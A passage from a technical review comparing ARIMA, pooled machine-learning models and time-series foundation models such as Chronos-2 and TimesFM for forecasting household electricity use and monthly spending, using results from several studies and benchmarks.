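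For single homes, these forecasts were more accurate than those of a similar boosted model that assumed a normal distribution after a square-root transform. The normal model's distributions were too narrow. For the total of 1,000 homes, the normal model was more accurate, because sums of many irregular loads are close to normal. *Probabilistic load forecasting for the low voltage network* (2022) describes other work with a similar result, where a neural network that predicted quantiles beat a normal distribution that varied by time of day.

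Ben Taieb and colleagues also compared the boosted models with a much simpler method, which groups a home's past readings by time of day and takes the quantiles of each of the 48 groups. The boosted models were clearly better for the first few half-hours, when recent use still helped, but after that they were only about as accurate as the simple method. Even with 17,500 readings, a flexible model could learn little about tomorrow evening beyond the daily pattern. In *Additive stacking for disaggregate electricity demand forecasting*, Capezza, Palumbo and colleagues (2021) likewise say that single homes are hard to forecast partly because the signal is weak relative to the noise.

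### Borrowing from unrelated series

Foundation models pool data much more widely, training mostly on series unrelated to households. The forecaster then gives the trained model a household's history and receives a forecast, without estimating any coefficients.

Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, describe such a network, which Amazon developed and which has 120 million parameters. It processes a record in five steps:

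1. It subtracts the record's average, divides by its standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that behaves like a logarithm for large values. In a long record with an average of 20 kWh and a standard deviation of 5, a day of 70 kWh becomes 3.0 instead of 10, so one extreme day has limited influence.
2. It attaches to each value its position in time and a marker for whether the value is present or missing.
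3. It cuts the record into patches of equal length and fills any empty places at the start with zeros marked as missing. If a patch held 16 values, a 20-day record would take up two patches with 12 empty places.
4. Layers of the network combine information across the patches of one series and across related series, if the forecaster supplies any.
5. The network produces 21 quantiles for every future step at once and converts them back to kWh.

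Training adjusted the network's parameters to minimise the pinball loss, the same measure that Ben Taieb and colleagues used. The training data combined real series, including 370 electricity series, with simulated ones. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the report, lists random AR and exponential smoothing processes among the building blocks of the simulations.

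A network with many parameters can work on a short record because its training data supply much of the information. For simulated AR series, the forecast with the lowest average error weighs each possible set of coefficients by how common it is in the training data and how well it fits the record. A well-trained network approximates this forecast. The training data largely determine the result when a household has 15 readings, but the household's own record largely determines it when there are 1,500. The method resembles partial pooling, with the training collection in place of a group of similar homes. If households behave differently from the training series, a short record provides little information to correct the mismatch.

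Google's TimesFM works similarly. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) describes the original version, which its developers trained on 100 billion data points. TimesFM also cuts a series into patches, but it reads them in order and combines each patch only with earlier ones. It then predicts what follows the last patch. For a long horizon, it adds its forecast to the history and predicts again. The later TimesFM-2.5 still forecasts each series separately. Unlike Chronos-2, it has no built-in way to learn from related series or use weather data, according to the comparison by Ansari and colleagues.

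### What a very short history costs

Pretrained models still need data from the household itself. Chronos-2 scales each series by the mean and standard deviation of its record. With five independent readings, the mean has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations, and the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 35%, compared with 16% for 20 readings. Five daily readings also don't cover a full week. The network receives only the relative position of each reading, so it can't identify Fridays unless the forecaster supplies the weekday as an extra input.

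Related series can make up for part of the data that a short series lacks. Chronos-2 can forecast a group of series together, using patterns from one to forecast another. Ansari and colleagues found that this helped especially on Chronos Benchmark II, a set of 27 forecasting tasks in which most series are short. The table compares that benchmark with GIFT-Eval, which emphasises frequent readings and long horizons. The scores show how much lower a model's MASE was than the seasonal-naive forecast's.

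| Benchmark | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 | Automatic ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos Benchmark II (mostly under 300 observations) | 26.5% | 23.3% | not tested |
| GIFT-Eval (97 tasks) | 30.2% | 29.5% | −7.4% |

Chronos-2's lead over TimesFM-2.5 is larger on the short series, as one would expect if sharing information matters most there. Unfortunately, there is no ARIMA score for the short series, where estimation error is likely to affect a local model most. ARIMA's negative score on GIFT-Eval means it did worse than repeating the last cycle, but many of those series have several cycles, which a standard seasonal ARIMA model can't represent.

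Chronos-2's developers ran these comparisons. The model's training data overlapped with the training portions of some GIFT-Eval data sets, but not with the test portions. The overlap probably matters little, because a version trained only on simulated series did almost as well on both benchmarks.

German consumer price data are closer to monthly household spending in length and frequency. Ansari and colleagues used them to forecast prices for 110 product groups 3 and 12 months ahead. When Chronos-2 forecast each product group separately, it was about as accurate as automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing. When it forecast related products together, such as different kinds of food, it beat both on most items. In this test, pretraining improved on ARIMA only when the model also used related series.

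### The 2026 test on the Texas grid

Za'ter and Hodge reached a much less favourable conclusion about using foundation models without further training. They forecast electricity demand in zones of the Texas grid a day ahead, using readings taken every five minutes. They also trained the models on up to a year of local data and compared them with networks that had no pretraining. The table shows the mean absolute error as a percentage of peak demand.

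| Model | No local training | 20% of the local data | All of the local data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 7.8 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Tiny Time Mixer | 12.3 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer, no pretraining | | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Recurrent network, no pretraining | | 9.2 | 3.8 |

Pretraining helped most when local data were scarce. TimesFM's error was 44% lower than the recurrent network's with a fifth of the data, and 25% lower with all of it. Even a fifth of the data is about 21,000 readings per zone, far more than a short household record contains. Za'ter and Hodge write that foundation models often did better with 20% of the data than the recurrent network did with all of it, but their own figures for demand show the opposite.

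The errors without local training are hard to interpret. Za'ter and Hodge judged them too high for running a grid, but they didn't test ARIMA or a seasonal-naive forecast, so it's unclear whether the models beat a simple rule. The models received at most two days of history, which is too short to show the weekly cycle. The study also left out Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, and it forecast the demand of whole zones, not single homes.

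### Related data or a bigger collection?

Where plenty of related data exist, training on them can still beat a general model. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on the flow of 1,582 German rivers, with forecasts scored so that 1 is perfect and 0 is as good as always forecasting the average. Its median score was 0.15 using past flow alone and 0.68 when rainfall and other weather data were added. Recurrent networks trained on all the rivers together scored 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched them only after further training on the same rivers.

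The result was the opposite for the exchange of carbon and heat between land and air at 65 sites. Chronos-2, with weather data and no local training, was more accurate than boosted trees, whether the trees were trained on each site separately or on all sites together. More relevant training data therefore don't guarantee that a pooled model will be more accurate than one with no local training.

In both cases, adding weather data improved Chronos-2's forecasts considerably. Information about events can also help. In a retail example, Chronos-2 could not predict the end of a long closure from past sales, but it could when given a variable for whether the shop was open. A family's holiday dates could similarly improve forecasts of its electricity use, though few utilities would have them.

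A newly connected home has no readings for these networks to scale or continue. Chronos-2 doesn't yet accept fixed characteristics such as floor area or type of heating, though Ansari and colleagues list adding them as future work. A forecaster can start with the average profile of similar homes and give the home's own readings more weight as they arrive.

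## What tests on real households show

In Neupane's comparison of 24 forecasting set-ups in Erbil, ARIMA did almost as well as the best foundation model. This comparison is the most careful household test that includes ARIMA. But each home had about four years of daily readings before the test, so the result is weak evidence about short records. Most tests with shorter histories leave ARIMA out or cover only a few homes.

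### Daily electricity use in Erbil

Neupane held back the last 359 days, from June 2024 to June 2025, for testing. Each model forecast the next 30 days for all 38 homes on 48 test dates, spaced a week apart. Neupane used an automatic search with a weekly cycle to choose each home's ARIMA model. To keep the search fast, Neupane fitted these models to only the latest 730 days, re-estimated them every four weeks and supplied new readings in between. The foundation models were not trained on the Erbil data and received up to 512 days of each home's history.

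The table gives the MASE for forecasts one to seven days ahead, followed by each model's error as a share of the seasonal-naive forecast's error. N-HiTS is a neural network that forecasts at several time resolutions, and LightGBM, like XGBoost, combines many regression trees.

| Model | Fitted to | MASE, one week | Relative error, one day | Relative error, one week | Relative error, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
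| Chronos-2 | Unrelated series | 0.673 | 0.746 | 0.780 | 0.810 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Unrelated series | 0.674 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.807 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | Each home | 0.683 | 0.763 | 0.791 | 0.824 |
| Automatic ARIMA | Each home | 0.683 | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.825 |
| XGBoost | All 38 homes | 0.688 | 0.768 | 0.796 | 0.809 |
| N-HiTS | All 38 homes | 0.691 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| LightGBM | All 38 homes | 0.698 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.808 |
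| Seasonal naive | | 0.861 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For forecasts one week ahead, ARIMA's MASE was 1.5% higher than Chronos-2's. Its mean absolute error was 5.60 kWh a day, compared with 5.53 for Chronos-2. The two models tied on squared error, each explaining 63.6% of the variance in use, although much of that variance is the difference between large and small homes. Chronos-2's lead was small but consistent. One day ahead, its forecast distributions were significantly better than those of all 23 alternatives. It completed the whole test in 8.5 seconds on a graphics processor, while the ARIMA models took 17 minutes.

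Scarce data can hardly explain even this small gap, because estimating an AR(3) model from 730 readings adds only about 0.5% to the MSFE by the earlier formula.

Pooling data from the 38 homes did not improve one-week forecasts. N-HiTS gave better forecast distributions than local exponential smoothing in 42% of homes, and the two tree methods did so in 11%. At 30 days, the tree methods' point forecasts had errors about 2% lower than ARIMA's. Neupane did not include a pooled AR model, so the test does not separate the effect of pooling from that of a nonlinear form.

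The models had similar accuracy because their inputs contained little useful information beyond the recent level of use. The average of the last seven days accounted for 75% of the improvement in fit that LightGBM obtained from its inputs. The leading models' 30-day forecasts were nearly flat lines at the recent level, which an ARIMA model with one difference and one past error can also produce. No model predicted the start of the heating season. The one-week MASE for an average of seven models was 0.49 for forecasts made on 24 November 2024 and 1.17 for those made a week later.

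Adding temperature, humidity and weekend terms raised ARIMA's MASE from 0.683 to 0.691, slightly increasing its error. But Neupane found that the temperature values on 68% of the dates exactly matched those on at least two other dates. Someone had probably filled gaps in the record by copying one year's weather. The copied values cover almost the whole test period, so we can't tell from this test whether better weather data would have helped.

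### Half-hourly use in Ireland

ARIMA did much worse on 909 Irish homes. In *Next-day Load Forecasting with Smart Meter Data Using Global Recurrent Neural Networks*, Genov, Petridis and colleagues (2023) forecast the next 24 hours from half-hourly readings. They used about 16 months of data for fitting, a further month for tuning and a final month for testing. They fitted a seasonal ARIMA model to each home separately, with external inputs such as weather and calendar variables, but do not report its orders.

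| Model | Fitted to | Mean absolute error (kWh) | Typical error (kWh) | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with seasonal inputs | All homes | 0.331 | 0.571 | 0.856 |
| LightGBM | All homes | 0.342 | 0.611 | 1.148 |
| LightGBM | Each home | 0.340 | 0.613 | 1.147 |
| Simple neural network | Each home | 0.380 | 0.595 | 0.865 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | Each home | 0.442 | 0.653 | 1.313 |
| Previous day repeated | | 0.419 | 0.732 | 1.229 |

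How well ARIMA did depends on the error measure. Compared with repeating the previous day, ARIMA had a 5% higher mean absolute error but an 11% lower typical error. Compared with the pooled recurrent network, its mean absolute error was 34% higher and its typical error was 14% higher. Typical error is the fairer measure for comparing ARIMA with the network, because the researchers also trained the network to minimise squared error.

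The two LightGBM rows compare the same kind of model with and without pooling. Their errors are nearly identical, so with 16 months of half-hourly data, adding data from other homes helped almost not at all. The simple neural network, like ARIMA, used only each home's own data, but its typical error was 9% lower. ARIMA therefore did worse mostly because of either its linear form or the way the researchers set it up, not because it lacked data from other homes.

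The test covered only one month, from early December to 2 January, so Christmas had a large influence on the scores. The MASE scores are also hard to reconcile with the other scores, since LightGBM had a lower mean absolute error than the simple network but a MASE a third higher. This could happen if LightGBM's largest relative errors were in homes with small, steady consumption.

### From one to five homes

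ARIMA's worst result comes from Manoj, already discussed as a weak baseline, where seasonal ARIMA's typical error was 4.5 times that of repeating the previous day. The test used a single British home from the REFIT data set, with roughly 12,000 hourly readings for training. The ARIMA model, with orders (1,1,1)(1,1,0), received the day of the week as a number from 0 to 6. A linear model can only use such a number to make consumption rise or fall steadily from Monday to Sunday, but this home's consumption fell sharply at weekends. XGBoost and three other flexible models beat repeating the previous day. Of those three, LightGBM had a typical error of 455 watts, a recurrent network 517, and a Temporal Fusion Transformer, which is a larger neural network, 482.

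A very small ARIMA model can do well. *A Comparison of Nineteen Various Electricity Consumption Forecasting Approaches* (2016) covers five Turkish homes. For two of them, the best of the 19 methods on data with a cycle of 12 was a seasonal ARIMA model with a single weight:

y(t) = c + Φ1 y(t−12) + e(t)

This equation adjusts the value from one cycle earlier towards the average and needs only two coefficients. In a third home, a regression and a classical seasonal decomposition did best. The researchers chose each home's method by its error and then used that method to forecast the next three months, so these errors probably measure how well the methods fit past data rather than how accurately they forecast new data.

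### Monthly spending at a bank

Scarce data matters much more for spending records because they are short. *Uncertainty Modelling in Deep Networks* (Brando, Rodríguez-Serrano and colleagues, 2018) used data from the Spanish bank BBVA. Each series had 24 monthly totals for one customer contract and one category, such as groceries or salary. The researchers trained pooled models on 2 million series to forecast the 25th month, then tested them on another million.

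They did not report a test of ARIMA. Their preliminary tests of Holt–Winters, a form of exponential smoothing with a trend and a seasonal pattern, gave poor results. They suggest that methods fitted to one series at a time need a longer history. The table gives each method's mean absolute error, as an amount of money, for all series and for the half that the method ranked as most predictable. The last method in the table ranked series by its own estimate of uncertainty, and the others ranked them by the variance of past spending.

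| Forecast | All series | Most predictable half |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 504 | 67.8 |
| Last month | 607 | 94.5 |
| Average of the 24 months | 492 | 67.5 |
| Pooled random forest | 232 | 25.2 |
| Pooled simple neural network | 193 | 23.5 |
| Pooled recurrent network that also estimates uncertainty | 218 | 15.2 |

The simple network's error was 61% lower than the 24-month average's, a far larger gain than in any of the electricity studies. This may be partly because the simple rules suited the data badly. The average did hardly better than a forecast of zero, although most of the series had some spending in the test month. Occasional large payments would produce this pattern. If a household pays an insurance bill of 600 once a year, the monthly average is 50. In the month of the bill, the average misses by 550 and a forecast of zero misses by 600. Repeating the value from the same month last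 year would forecast the bill correctly, but Brando and colleagues did not test that rule.

An ARIMA model fitted to one such series would have to estimate the yearly cycle from two payments, and seasonal differencing would leave only 12 values. A pooled model can learn from thousands of other customers that a payment is often followed by another 12 months later.

One of the pooled models resembles an AR(24) model, but it gives each past monthly value its own curve instead of a single weight and adds up the results. When the researchers left out the 0.5% of series with the most variable past spending, this additive model's error was 192, compared with 418 for the average and 146 for the simple neural network. It therefore achieved 83% of the network's improvement over the average. Pooling was essential because no local model could estimate 24 curves from 24 observations. The additive model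 was also fragile, and its average error rose to 7,540 when the most variable series were included.

The results apply only to series that the bank's system had already selected for forecasting. The bank could reduce the recurrent network's average error from 218 to 15 by showing customers only the forecasts for the most predictable half.

### Recent benchmarks without ARIMA

Three recent benchmarks test foundation models on household electricity data but leave out ARIMA, so they can't show how much replacing ARIMA with a foundation model would improve household forecasts.

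Only one of the three papers, *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting* (Meyer, Zapata Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), is entirely about single homes. It uses hourly data from 314 homes in Britain and Germany to compare foundation models with four neural networks, trained on the latest year of data from all the homes, and with two simple rules: repeating the last value, and averaging recent days by hour of the day. Three foundation models were left out of the tests on the largest data set, which covers 254 Scottish homes, to avoid testing them on data they had already seen.

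The best foundation models were about as accurate as the best network trained on these homes. But Lag-Llama and Moirai, two earlier foundation models, were less accurate than the average for each hour of the day on every data set Meyer and colleagues tested them on. For the 20 REFIT homes, the mean absolute error was 0.53 standard deviations for Chronos-Bolt, 0.58 for the hourly average and 1.77 for Moirai.

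The gap between the foundation models and the hourly average narrowed when the error measure allowed peaks to be up to one hour early or late, an adjustment meant to reduce the double penalty. In the REFIT homes, Chronos-Bolt's mean absolute error was 8% lower than the hourly average's, but its adjusted error was only 2% lower. The best foundation model on the adjusted measure had an error 4% lower than the hourly average's.

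*A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) covers three levels of the electricity system: a German transmission area, 200 local feeders and 287 individual customers in Portugal. Only the last group is relevant to single homes, and its source collection also includes shops and industrial firms. The models had over three years of hourly readings and forecast the next four days. The simple rule repeated the last day of the same type (workday, Saturday, or Sunday or holiday).

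The best model's error was 60% lower than the simple rule's for the transmission area, 42% lower for the feeders and 23% lower for individual customers. Even a pooled linear model with weather and calendar inputs beat the simple rule at every level. These margins are somewhat optimistic because the weather inputs included observations and very short-range forecasts that would not be available four days ahead.

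Chronos-2 had the lowest average error for individual customers, but its training data included the earlier part of these series. Compared with a Transformer (a neural network of the same general type) trained on these customers, Chronos-2 was significantly better for 14% of them and significantly worse for 39%. Hertel and colleagues explain that its largest gains were on the series that were hardest to forecast.

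*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range, with 54 data sets in nine categories. Chronos-2, without local training, had a median scaled error of 0.472, compared with 0.611 for XGBoost and 0.696 for random forests, both of which the researchers tuned and trained on each data set's full history. But these medians combine households with wind farms, national demand, electricity prices and electric-car charging, and the household data include single homes and groups of 2 to 80. Accuracy improved with aggregation and was strongly related to spectral entropy, a measure that is high when a series resembles random noise. The overall lead over XGBoost therefore does not reliably indicate Chronos-2's lead in a single home.

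### Shortening the history of the same homes

Meyer and colleagues tested how record length affects accuracy by giving each model only the latest 24, 96 or 168 hours of data from the same homes. The table gives mean absolute errors for the next 24 hours, in standard deviations of each home's use. PatchTST is the most accurate of the networks trained on these homes.

| Input per home | Chronos-Bolt | TimesFM 2.0 | PatchTST | Average by hour of day | Last value repeated |
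|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 96 hours | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 168 hours | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

With one day of input, PatchTST's error was 20% lower than that of the average by hour of the day, which in this case just repeats yesterday. With a week of input, it was only 9% lower. PatchTST had learned typical household patterns from a year of training data, and this knowledge helped most when the home's own recent history was shortest, which fits the theory of partial pooling. The foundation models lacked that specific training but made better use of a longer input, and they overtook PatchTST at 96 hours.

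Hertel and colleagues found a week of input much less useful. With one week, Chronos-2 barely beat their simple rule at any level of the grid. Its forecasts improved quickly with more history, and a month of input worked nearly as well as the maximum of 8,192 hours (about 11 months). The simple rule was harder to beat in this test because it distinguished weekends and holidays from workdays. A one-week input contains only one Saturday and one Sunday, which is not enough to show whether that weekend was typical.

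Unlike those two tests, *Household Electricity Demand Forecasting* shortened the data used to fit an ARIMA model, but for only two homes. ARIMA improved with more days of training in the American home, but extra days made no significant difference in the German one, where electricity use followed nearly the same pattern every day.

The choice of training days also mattered in the American home, where ARIMA's mean percentage error was 94% when the researchers trained it on consecutive days and 76% when they used three earlier days of the same weekday. In the German home this choice made almost no difference, but fitting a separate model to each appliance and adding up the forecasts reduced ARIMA's error from 43% to 29%. When data are scarce, choosing relevant observations can therefore improve forecasts more than adding a few more days.

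### Comparing the studies

| Study | Homes | History per home | Time step | ARIMA model | Error measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neupane | 38 | About 4 years; latest 2 for ARIMA | Day | Automatic, weekly cycle | MASE | ARIMA 1.5% worse than Chronos-2, 21% better than seasonal naive |
| Genov and colleagues | 909 | About 16 months | Half-hour | Seasonal, with external inputs | Mean absolute error | ARIMA 34% worse than pooled network, 5% worse than repeating the previous day |
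| Manoj | 1 | About 16 months | Hour | Fixed order, daily cycle | Typical error | ARIMA 4.5 times the error of repeating the previous day |
| *Household Electricity Demand Forecasting* | 2 | 3 to 7 days | 15 to 60 minutes | Automatic | Percentage error | ARIMA and its rivals rarely beat repeating the last value |
| Brando and colleagues | 1 million test series | 24 months | Month | None | Mean absolute error | Pooled network 61% better than the series average |
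| Meyer and colleagues | 314 | 1 to 7 days of input | Hour | None | Scaled absolute error | Best foundation models about 15% better than the hourly average with a week of input |
| Hertel and colleagues | 287 customers, not all homes | Over 3 years | Hour | None | Scaled absolute error | Best model 23% better than repeating the last similar day |
| Obermeier and colleagues | Single homes, groups and other energy data | Varies | Varies | None | Scaled typical error | Chronos-2 23% better than XGBoost across all data |

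In the larger electricity studies, a good model usually beats a simple rule by 15 to 25% in single homes. The margin is much larger for a whole region. In Erbil, ARIMA cut the error of the seasonal-naive forecast by 21% at one week, almost as much as the best models, which cut it by 22%.

ARIMA's results probably differed so much between Erbil and Ireland largely because of the time step. Daily totals don't change when a family cooks at 7 p.m. instead of 6 p.m., and they have no daily cycle. Half-hourly readings contain both the irregular timing and the two overlapping cycles that a standard ARIMA model handles badly. The Erbil models also had automatically selected orders and frequent updates. The REFIT comparison had neither, which helps explain why ARIMA did so much worse there than in Ireland, even though both tests used data with a strong daily pattern.

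Differences in record length are the most likely reason the studies disagree about pooling. Each home in the Erbil and Ireland studies had hundreds or thousands of observations, so pooling had little estimation error to remove. The bank's customers had only 24 each, and pooled models did far better than the simple rules. The number of series may also have mattered, since the bank had 2 million for training and Erbil had 38. Foundation models, which draw on a much larger collection of series, did forecast more accurately than local models in most of the Erbil homes.

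None of these studies compared ARIMA with a pooled linear model on short records from many homes, which would directly test the scarce-data explanation. The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of shorter records in Erbil. With 30 daily readings per home instead of 730, estimation error would raise the typical error of an AR(3) model by about 6%. ARIMA's deficit against Chronos-2 would then grow from 1.5% to about 8% if Chronos-2 lost no accuracy from the shorter history. The tests with shorter inputs show that Chronos-2 would lose some accuracy, so the actual gap would probably be smaller unless the automatic search also chose worse models.
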